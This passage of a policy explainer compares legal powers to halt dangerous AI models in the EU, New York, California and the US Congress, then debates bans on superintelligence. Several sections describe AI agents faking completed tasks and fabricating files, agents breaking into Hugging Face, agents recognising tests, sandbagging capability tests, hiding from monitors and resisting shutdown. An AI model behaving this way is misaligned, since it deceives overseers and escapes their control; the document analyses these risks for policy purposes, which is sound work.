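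The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself or through experts. It may then hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and can accept binding promises instead of issuing an order. The act sets no deadline for this process. A developer can ask the EU's courts to annul a decision, but the decision remains in force unless the courts suspend it.

The act does not specify how much risk is acceptable. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, leaves that to developers. A company that signs the code sets and justifies its own criteria for each systemic risk, usually based on levels of capability, and must add a safety margin for uncertainty. It promises to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if the remaining risks are acceptable under those criteria. Otherwise it must add safeguards, or hold back, restrict, withdraw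 or recall the model.

This resembles a safety floor, except that the owner sets the level. An owner short of money has a reason to choose a level it can afford, and the Commission would then have to show that the level was too low. The code is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused and must satisfy the Commission another way.

By early December 2026, four months after gaining the power, the Commission had not used it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The power would also have been hard to use against the prototype behind most of the damage at Hugging Face, because the act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market.

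### How New York lost its safety test

New York briefly had a law that would have barred unsafe frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original text barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from certain causes such as biological weapons.

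Developers would not have needed permission in advance. The state's attorney general would have had to sue and prove that the risk was unreasonable. American courts usually consider cost when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable, as they did in the first asbestos case, so a developer could have argued that a safeguard cost more than it was worth. A developer that could not afford a worthwhile safeguard would have had a much weaker defence.

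The clause never took effect. Hochul had signed the act on condition that legislators amend it, and on 27 March 2026 she signed a version without the clause. The amendments also removed a yearly outside audit and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. They mainly brought New York's law close to California's, which relies on disclosure, so that companies could follow much the same rules in both states. The White House was urging Congress at the time to override state AI laws, which may have made a shared approach more attractive.

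The clause itself was also open to a reasonable objection, because it set no numerical threshold for unreasonable risk and a developer could not have known before a release what a court would later decide. Supporters could answer that companies have lived with the same uncertainty under negligence law for generations, and that the state could have published guidance. Removing the clause avoided the uncertainty but also removed the only part of the act under which a model could be kept off the market because it was dangerous.

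The amended act still contains a different kind of bar. From 1 January 2027, a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, so a company can file one whether or not its model is safe.

Large developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules, but it would have trouble using that power to restore a ban that legislators removed.

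### Disclosure laws and voluntary tests

California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If a company's plan commits it to holding back a model with certain dangerous abilities, the state could fine the company for releasing one. But the company wrote the plan and can change it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Illinois's law, SB 315, requires yearly outside audits, which can reveal that a developer is breaking its own rules but do not bar the release of a model.

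The US federal government has not made even testing mandatory. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued on 2 June 2026, sets up a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release, according to ML Strategies. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licences, clearances or permits, according to MeriTalk.

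Ten days after that order, the same administration forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Officials had no power designed for AI, so they used export controls, which did not require them to publish their evidence or their conditions.

### What the FRONTIER Act would weigh

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, would give the federal government a power designed specifically for stopping AI models. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. The bill sets one standard for judging a developer's safety work and another for stopping a model.

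Federally licensed private auditors would apply the first standard to "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. The auditor would ask whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. This cost-benefit test is unusual because it leaves out the cost of the safeguards.

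The invented system with $4 billion of yearly benefits would fail this test without its safety measure, because its expected harm is $5 billion a year. If the yearly chance of disaster were 0.75% instead of 1%, the expected harm would be $3.75 billion and the system would pass. Adding the $3 billion measure, which removes nine tenths of the risk, would still leave society $375 million a year better off. But the definition does not require further precautions, even cheap ones, once benefits exceed the risk.

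The test can also approve a system that is not worth running. If the measure cost $6 billion a year, the protected system would still pass, because its $4 billion of benefits exceeds the $500 million of remaining harm. But society would lose $2.5 billion a year after paying for the measure. The owner might well close such a system without being ordered to, but if a state subsidised the measure, the test would not show the loss.

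A developer whose model failed the assessment would face few direct consequences. The auditor would recommend corrections, and the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing an assessment or misreporting its results, but no specific penalty for leaving a model below the standard. A developer that could not afford the corrections might be able to say so and keep the model in use, unless the danger was great enough for an emergency order.

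### When could the government order an emergency stop?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also contribute by helping someone make or release a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. Auditors would have to report such a risk to the secretary within 72 hours of finding it.

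Under the bill, an "imminent" risk may include the risk of a disaster that is not near. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material *risk* of the harm. A model that runs today with a 1% yearly chance of disaster arguably presents a risk now. On that reading, the secretary could stop an owner that could not afford to reduce the chance. The owner would reply that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless in a section about emergencies, and a court would have to decide.

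An order would go through several stages:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger leaves no time for that, the chance comes afterwards. The order lasts at most 45 days.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, and must decide within 30 days of the request.
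3. The secretary can then issue a final order, with written reasons, for up to 90 days. Each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington, which may overturn it if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful.

No court could review a provisional order until the final order, except on constitutional claims. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, so a similar suspension could begin and end before a judge examined the evidence. The hearing is also a weak check, because the secretary who issued the order decides the result. Even so, Anthropic would have been better off under the bill than it was in June, because it would have received the evidence, a written list of conditions for lifting the order, and an answer within 14 days to any request to lift it.

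Cost is not part of the decision. The order must describe any correction that could remove the danger, but the secretary may also stop a model that no correction would make safe. The power applies to any frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

An order could restrict only certain users or uses, so hospitals might keep using a model that was barred for everyone else. It would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so that an owner could not evade it by retraining. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and deliberate ones could lead to ten years in prison.

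The bill would make this the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. They could no longer use export controls for that purpose, though they might still use them by claiming a different one.

### The November redraft

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Those categories include requirements to get state approval before training or releasing a model, so the bill would block a state licence. They do not clearly include an emergency shutdown.

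On 19 November, Trahan outlined a version that would override only the weaker state laws. A week later, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that she had not yet published the new text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says the new version would also require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement, a practice known as recursive self-improvement.

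Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. Democrats may not need him in the new Congress, since they won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. But they would still lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto.

### Acting after an incident

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would let the government act only after something had gone wrong. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it once the department had determined that one of these incidents had occurred:

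- Someone or something interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system behaved in a way nobody intended and caused at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage.
- The system hid an ability, intention or action from monitoring or shutdown software.
- People lost control of the system, for example because it changed its own safety restrictions without permission.

This trigger is narrower than the one in the FRONTIER Act because even a convincing forecast of disaster would not be enough. It is also wider, since an incident could be enough even if it hurt nobody. The department would first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and its response would have to be proportionate to the incident. The department might slow a system down or suspend some accounts instead of closing the whole service.

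A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider and could expect an answer within five days. If the department did not answer, the request would fail. The request would not suspend the order, and disobeying the order could cost the company $20 million a day. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

The bill does not let a company avoid an order by arguing that compliance is too expensive. The department must consider the burden on small businesses before any order, when it updates the definition of who is covered. The starting definition covers systems that took more than $100 million in computing power to develop and earned the company at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this excludes a new model, which earned nothing in the year before its release. Since developers replace models within months, the exclusion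 could cover much of a model's working life. The department could correct this by rule.

The bill would probably not have covered the breach that prompted it. It applies only to incidents that happen outside structured testing and involve a system the company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The agents arguably left the test when they entered another company's computers, but OpenAI was still not offering the model to others. The bill would not affect open-weight models either, as the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu acknowledges.

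Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January. In late November it was still in committee.

### California's proposed emergency halts

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California AI safety bill that included a shutdown requirement. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that Newsom revived the idea in September 2026 after a series of incidents involving AI agents. A state report followed in November.

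California has proposed letting officials halt an AI model if they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order when the danger had passed. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the power is meant for cases in which a company refuses to contain its own system.

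The proposal gives developers more protection than the FRONTIER Act does. It requires "compelling" evidence, which is a higher standard than the Act's "adequate" evidence. An order would take effect at once, but the developer would not have to wait for a final order before asking a court to suspend it.

The report also proposes minimum safety standards, which would be a greater threat to an owner that could not afford safety. The state would set these standards to apply from training to release, and independent organisations would test whether companies met them, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Depending on how legislators wrote the penalties, a company might have to withdraw a model that fell short even if no catastrophe was near. The state could also limit the use of AI to design new AI. None of these proposals is binding,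 and legislators could not introduce bills on them until they returned on 7 December.

### Review before release

The American AI Security Act comes closest to a licence. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. Developers of the most powerful models would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, access to each model before first releasing it and before releasing any substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30, to look for abilities that could help someone launch a serious cyberattack or build a chemical, biological or radiological weapon.

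According to MeriTalk, a developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. If a recommended safeguard cost more than the developer could pay, the model would stay off the market, even if no catastrophe were imminent. The European Commission's power could have a similar effect, but the American review would apply to every covered model, not only those that had already caused concern.

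If the NSA missed its deadline, however, the developer could release the model anyway, so the burden of proof would fall back on the reviewers. If five companies each released a new version every nine weeks, as OpenAI did after GPT-5, and every review took the full 60 days, the agency would have almost five reviews under way at any time. A staff shortage could then allow a model to be released unexamined.

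Gottheimer argues that private testers cannot replace the NSA because they lack capacity and security clearances. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* quotes him as denying that the aim is to stop AI or stifle innovation. The default supports that claim, since a slow agency could delay a release by only two months. But the default makes little sense for a model with open weights, because a finding made after release would be useless.

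### Should a court decide?

In October 2026 Anthropic suggested that courts decide whether to stop a dangerous model. That would address part of its complaint about the June order, because a judge has no stake in the government's trade policy or its relations with a particular company. The government would have to present evidence, and the developer could respond to it.

But judges know less about AI than specialist regulators do, and they usually depend on the two sides to explain it. Some of the evidence may also be secret. If a model were already attacking computers, a full trial would take too long. In an emergency, American courts can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, normally for up to 14 days. Legislators could let an official stop a model immediately but make the order lapse unless a judge confirmed it within a fixed number of days.

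### Which powers reach an owner that cannot pay?

European authorities can act against an owner even when it simply cannot afford to make its system safe. The American AI Security Act would let the NSA do the same for the most powerful models, and California's proposed minimum standards might have a similar effect. New York's original clause could have barred a frontier model whose owner could not afford to make it safe, but the amended act cannot.

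The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders require an imminent danger. California's proposed halts require either an imminent danger or a serious risk of losing control, and the AI Kill Switch Act requires an incident. Under any of these, a model could probably keep running if it posed a moderate risk that its owner could not afford to fix. Senator Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligent AI would not depend on a finding about a particular owner.

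The American thresholds also exclude many of the owners most likely to be short of money. The hypothetical ten-person start-up that runs a swarm of hacking agents would probably rent its model from a larger company, so it would not count as a frontier developer. Its revenue would also be far below the thresholds in New York's registration rule and the AI Kill Switch Act. The government could prosecute it for breaking into computers, but only after the break-ins had happened. Companies large enough to meet the thresholds can pay for most safeguards, so their difficult cases are more likely to involve safeguards that do not exist or that cost more than the model earns.

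The table compares the powers and proposals. "Cost" means the cost of making the system safe.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Who must prove what | Does cost count? | Time limits | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU forbidden uses (in force) | A use on the list | National authorities | The authority: that the use fits the definition | No | None for the ban itself | National courts |
| EU procedure for risky systems (in force) | Danger to health, safety or fundamental rights | National authorities, with the Commission settling disputes | The authority: that the system breaks the act, or is high-risk and still dangerous | Only through proportionality | Up to 15 working days to correct a breach; three months for objections | National courts |
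| EU power over general-purpose models (in force) | A breach of the act or a systemic risk | The Commission | The Commission: that the measure is necessary and appropriate | Only through proportionality | None fixed | EU courts |
| New York's original clause (repealed) | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | A court | The state: that the risk was unreasonable | Probably | None | Higher courts |
| New York's amended act (from January 2027) | No disclosure statement or fee | The state's financial regulator | The developer: that it has filed and paid | No | Renewal at least every two years | State courts |
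| California's current law (in force) | Failure to publish or follow a safety plan; fines only | A court | The state: that the developer broke the law | Only if the developer's plan allows it | None for a halt | Higher courts |
| Federal testing order (in force) | None; voluntary | The developer | Nobody | The developer may consider it | Up to 30 days of access | Not needed |
| FRONTIER Act emergency orders (proposed) | Imminent catastrophic risk | The commerce secretary | The secretary: that adequate evidence supports the order | No | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | Hearing, then a federal court |
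| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | An incident outside testing | The Department of Homeland Security | The department: that an incident has occurred | Only in defining who is covered | Five days to answer a request for reconsideration | The department, or a federal appeals court within 60 days |
| American AI Security Act (proposed) | Release or major modification of a powerful model | The NSA | The developer gives access; the NSA must find any problem in time | Not as a general excuse | 30 days plus 30, then release by default | Presumably the ordinary rules for federal agencies |
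| California's emergency halts (proposed) | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | State officials | The state: compelling evidence of the danger | No, but the measure must be the least restrictive | Until the danger passes | Immediate request to a court |

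## Should the most capable AI be banned before anyone can show it is safe?

Most of the emergency powers that American legislators have proposed depend on officials noticing a danger in a particular model. Some researchers think a sufficiently capable agent could hide the danger from any test, however much its owner spent on testing. They conclude that governments should forbid anyone to build such an agent.

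### Why testing might not clear a capable agent

Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell made this argument about long-term planning agents in the journal *Science* in April 2024. These agents choose between plans according to how well each would serve a goal over a long period. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Berkeley research centre where Cohen was a fellow, reports their conclusion that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

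The argument runs as follows:

1. An agent with a long-term goal will usually achieve more of it if people cannot switch the agent off or retrain it.
2. A sufficiently capable agent can work this out, and can often tell when people are testing it.
3. A test either gives the agent a real chance to escape human control or does not. Without a real chance, a deceptive agent behaves well and the tester learns nothing. With one, the test itself may cause the disaster.
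4. No safe test can therefore distinguish a harmless agent from one that is waiting for an opportunity.
5. Losing control of such an agent might be irreversible, so nobody should build it.

An AI system could deceive people without malice. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the research, repeats Russell's example of a robot that fetches coffee. The robot cannot fetch coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to mislead anyone who might switch it off.

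How much a tester learns depends on how well the agent recognises tests. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that an agent is deceptive, and the agent then behaves well in 100 independent tests. If a deceptive agent gave itself away in one test in ten, it would have about a 1 in 38,000 chance (0.9¹⁰⁰) of passing them all, so a clean record would nearly prove that the agent was honest. If it gave itself away in one test in 1,000, it would pass them all 90% of the time, and the regulator's estimate would fall only from 20% to about 18%.

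The agent might not even need to recognise tests. It could behave well whenever there was some chance it was being tested, and misbehave only when it was nearly certain it was not. If its goal was for next year, for example, waiting until next month would do little to hinder it.

### Which steps the evidence supports

There is now good evidence that agents deceive the people they work for. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested agents on 200 tasks with broken tools or impossible instructions. Instead of reporting failure, the agents often guessed the answer, pretended to have done the work, used a different source without saying so or made up files. Explicitly forbidding deception and loosening the rules on answer format reduced the problem substantially but did not eliminate it.

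Covering up a failed task falls far short of planning to escape human control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came closer, but they hid poorly, leaving investigators a long record of their messages. Tests still catch some dishonest models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, and those failures are informative, but Cohen and colleagues are concerned with the models that pass.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) cites the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers exposed the cheating by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. They could do this safely because the only danger from the cars' cheating was pollution. Testers who released a capable AI agent to see how it behaved might not be able to regain control of it.

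It is less clear that AI training produces agents with long-term goals. Most current agents are language models that first learned to imitate human writing, and a system that imitates people need not pursue a single goal for years. But developers increasingly reward models for completing long tasks, which makes the argument more relevant than it was in 2024. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) says that improvements in reasoning could eventually lead to agents that plan much further ahead than people can, and agrees that nobody should develop them. It adds that future agents may keep learning while people use them. If so, they would change after any test done before release.

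The third step, that a tester learns nothing from good behaviour, assumes that testers can only watch what an agent does. If they could reliably read its plans, they might catch a deceptive agent before giving it a chance to escape. OpenAI already monitors its models' written reasoning and internal activity. This works only if the written reasoning reflects the model's actual plans and the detectors pick up the activity they are meant to detect, and nobody has shown that either condition would hold for an agent more capable than its makers. If such methods become reliable, the argument will support a strict licence instead of a ban.

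Cohen and colleagues also leave regulators to decide when an agent is "sufficiently capable". Testers can use ordinary tests on an agent too weak to deceive them, but a stronger agent could appear equally weak by failing a capability test on purpose.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, a short open letter calling for a ban on developing AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. Bengio and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton signed it. A signatory writing for RUSI, a British defence think tank, counted over 800 other prominent signatories. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* lists Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice among them.

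The letter would allow governments to lift the ban once there was both strong public support and a scientific consensus that developers could do the work safely and controllably, as Hunt summarises it in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*.

No company could meet these conditions by itself. The owner of a reactor can pay for a stronger sea wall and apply again, but a laboratory with a good safety method would still have to persuade most scientists in the field and then the public. The conditions prevent a company from approving its own work, but they could also keep a safe system barred for years because scientists disagreed. The letter does not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus or how to measure public support.

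### The American bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make the ban permanent. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September and Casar in the House a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* gives the announcement date as the date of introduction.

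The definition of superintelligence changed between the first announcement and the later press release. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the first announcement, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires systems to exceed human performance across most domains. Suppose an AI system did at least as well as people at 60 of 100 kinds of mental work, and better than people at 30 of those 60. The first definition would probably cover it, but the second would not. Under both versions, a system also qualifies if it is capable of disempowering humanity, regardless of how well it does other tasks.

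The bill also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Read literally, the ban on deception would cover many of the agents that fabricated files in the 2025 experiments.

The bill would impose a pause instead of a permanent ban on less advanced systems trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence could adjust that threshold every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or release one that was not already in use. An owner could not retrain a released model to repair a fault unless the bill makes an exception.

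After the pause, developers would submit their plans to the department before starting work and would need its final approval before releasing a system to the public. The bill combines a suspension followed by licensing with a ban that only Congress could lift. The suspension might last a long time, because a president or Senate that disliked the new department could leave it understaffed.

Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison or a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Companies could be forced to dissolve, a penalty the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". These penalties are far harsher than those for cost-related faults in other laws, and an owner could not avoid them by showing it had spent heavily on safety.

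The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for a "more measured approach". Both versions were still in committee in November. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January, when the new Congress meets.

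### The British bill

On 8 September, Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the UK Parliament, introduced a similar bill written by ControlAI, the campaign group Miotti runs. ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to overpower, evade or subvert the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police.

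Under the draft, anyone who deliberately or recklessly developed such a system could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and a court would normally order the model's weights destroyed. Developers could not defend deliberate work by pointing to its benefits or to a voluntary safety code. Even in recklessness cases, the court would give credit only for precautions meant to prevent a superintelligence from arising, not for those meant to control it afterwards.

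The draft has no procedure for lifting the ban if someone shows that superintelligence is safe. An owner could escape the ban only by showing that its system was too weak to overcome the authorities. A system able to overcome them would remain illegal even if it would reliably never do so. This follows from the view that nobody can verify good behaviour in such a system.

Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the proposed ban on superintelligence. The government called the ban the wrong approach. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law because they lack parliamentary time and government support.

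By the start of December, Burnham had partly changed his position. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. He proposed independent checks and openness about risks, but no ban. His principle does not settle what governments should do about a system if nobody can tell whether humans would keep control of it.

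### When waiting is worth its cost

Even if no test can show that a technology is safe, a society might still gain by using it. Two economic models help show when the society should wait.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, 2024) studies a technology that makes many industries more productive but may turn out to be disastrous. It assumes that society learns about the danger over time, that some industries cannot return to the old technology after a disaster, and that the damage grows with the technology's productivity. Under these assumptions, society should adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up as it becomes more confident that no disaster is coming.

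An invented example shows why. Suppose a technology is worth $100 billion if it is safe and costs $300 billion if it is dangerous, because its users cannot give it up. The chance that it is dangerous is 20%. If society adopts it now, the average result is

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = a gain of $20 billion.

Now suppose that waiting a year would reduce the benefits by $10 billion but would reveal whether the technology was dangerous. Society would adopt it only if it was safe, for an average gain of 0.8 × $90 billion, or $72 billion. Waiting is much better, even though immediate adoption would also have been worthwhile.

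If users could abandon a dangerous technology after losing only $20 billion, immediate adoption would bring an average of $76 billion, slightly more than waiting. Immediate adoption would also be better if society learned nothing during the year of waiting. Society would then face the same risk for a smaller possible gain, and the average gain would fall from $20 billion to $12 billion.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster improvement in a new technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. This holds when the possible damage is large and grows with productivity, because a later disaster would then hit a society with more at stake.

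The model deals with how fast industries should adopt a technology that already exists, so it supports delay and selective use more directly than a permanent ban. Its assumption about learning is also harder to defend for superintelligence. If a dangerous technology had a 30% chance each year of revealing its danger, five years without any sign of danger would reduce the estimated chance that it was dangerous from 20% to about 4%. But a deceptive agent might deliberately hide its danger for those five years. Under a ban, there would be no such agent to observe, so society would have to learn from research on weaker systems.

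### How much extinction risk growth could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2024) asks how long a society should keep using AI that makes people richer every year but might kill everyone. In his simplest example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction each year it is used. Society can stop at any time and keep the income it has reached.

Jones takes a year of life in the United States to be worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing every future year is then as bad as a permanent 6% cut in consumption. Since another year of AI would raise consumption permanently by 10%, society should continue. More generally, it should continue as long as

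v < g ÷ δ,

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. Here g ÷ δ is 10. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying, so v rises from 6 and society stops when it reaches 10.

The answer therefore depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people become richer.

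| If income doubles, an extra dollar is worth | Years of AI use | Total rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| half as much | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| a quarter as much | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| an eighth as much | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Economists use all three assumptions, and no experiment can show which is right for incomes nobody has ever had. Under the assumption in the first row, enough wealth could justify almost any risk. Under the second, even unlimited wealth would justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction, because the assumption limits how much better off money can make people.

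A small change in the risk also reverses the result. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, g ÷ δ falls to 5, below 6, so society should not use the AI for even one year under any of the three assumptions. The dividing line is about 1.7% a year, and nobody can measure the risk of superintelligence precisely enough to say whether it is above or below that.

Jones finds that people should accept much more risk from AI if it also lets them live longer, because extra years of life do not lose their value as quickly as extra money. Suppose someone expects to live another 40 years and AI would raise that to 60. Counting only their own expected years, they would be better off with AI if it carried a one-off risk of death below one in three, since two thirds of 60 is 40. They would accept much less risk if they also cared about people not yet born, who would never live if humanity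 went extinct.

The simple example treats the yearly risk as fixed. If a pause for research could reduce the risk from 2% to 1%, a society in the first row would go from rejecting the AI to using it for 40 years. That supports a ban that governments can lift when the research succeeds. A permanent ban makes sense in this model only if the risk will always be too high.

### Can a law define something that nobody has built?

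There is no agreed test for superintelligence. To apply the American definition, officials would have to list the domains of human thought, choose which humans to compare with the machine, and decide what score counts as exceeding them. A developer could also evade the definition by training a model to do badly on a few of the tests. Public usage does not help either, since President Trump said in September that he would call all AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake.

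Legislators can avoid much of this difficulty by regulating measurable precursors to superintelligence, much as the American tanker law specified double hulls. The British draft would require the government to monitor computing power and restrict improvements in four skills: hacking, manipulating people, obtaining money, and developing dangerous technologies such as weapons.

Such substitutes are clearer, but they can cover too little or too much. The open model Kimi K2.5 would fall below the American threshold, by Epoch AI's estimate of its training, although it came close to GPT-5 in ability. The British draft covers too much. It presumes that a developer whose work materially improves one of the four skills has run a substantial risk of helping to create a superintelligence. A company that built a better tool for finding software flaws could therefore come under suspicion, although prosecutors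 would still have to show that it had acted unreasonably. Uncertain boundaries are tolerable in a licensing system, where a developer can ask before it acts, but they are much harder to justify in a criminal law with a life sentence.

### Would a national ban only move the work?

A developer barred in one country may move to another. The British draft would not punish work done wholly outside the United Kingdom, so Google DeepMind, which is based in London, could presumably train its models elsewhere. Open models may also soon offer abilities similar to those of the barred systems.

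Sobel answers in an article for PoliticsHome that no country could use a superintelligence as a weapon, because nobody would control it. Sobel argues that it would endanger the country that built it as much as any other, so a government that let a rival go first would not give up a useful advantage. Miotti adds that a national ban must come with agreements between countries to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence. Both bills would require the government to seek such agreements. Sanders compares this task to Ronald Reagan's negotiation of a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev.

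This answer persuades only governments that share Sobel's view of the danger. Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A leader who believes his own engineers will probably keep control has a reason to race, even if he thinks his rival's engineers would fail. The campaign for a treaty therefore depends on convincing the main powers that the control problem is unsolved and then checking that they comply. Some developers might welcome a treaty. Hunt reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined it.

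### What would people lose by waiting?

ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, called the proposed ban a "profound mistake". Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific discoveries, raise productivity and lower costs for families. A ban would only delay some of these gains, but people who died waiting for a treatment would never benefit from it.

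About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent 1% of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to about 600,000 more deaths. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so by this rough calculation the delay would still save lives on average if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 14,000. If superintelligence could prevent 10% of deaths, the delay would have to reduce that chance by more than about 1 in 1,400.

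These are low thresholds for anyone who thinks the danger is serious, but a delay meets them only if it reduces the danger. If one country stopped for a year and a foreign laboratory built the same system a few months later, the delay might lead to deaths without reducing the danger.

Castro's objection also applies more strongly to the American bill's pause than to its ban on superintelligence. Doctors and scientists could keep using the models they already have, and Casar says he still hopes for medical breakthroughs from AI. A ban on superintelligence alone would deny doctors and scientists only what a superintelligent system could do that other AI could not. They would lose more under the pause, because it would stop ordinary improvements to every model above the threshold, including models that nobody thinks could overpower a government.

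### Does safety research need more capable models?

Researchers may be unable to solve the problems of advanced AI without advanced AI to study. OpenAI discovered some new kinds of failure only after its staff started using a model trained for long tasks. If that pattern continues, a ban could keep scientists from gathering the evidence that would justify lifting it.

Both bills could hinder such research. Scientists often fine-tune a model to find out how a fault arises, and the American pause would forbid this for covered systems. The British draft would make it a crime to have AI carry out AI research with little human direction, and it counts testing as research. A laboratory that let one model design and run safety tests on another might break the law.

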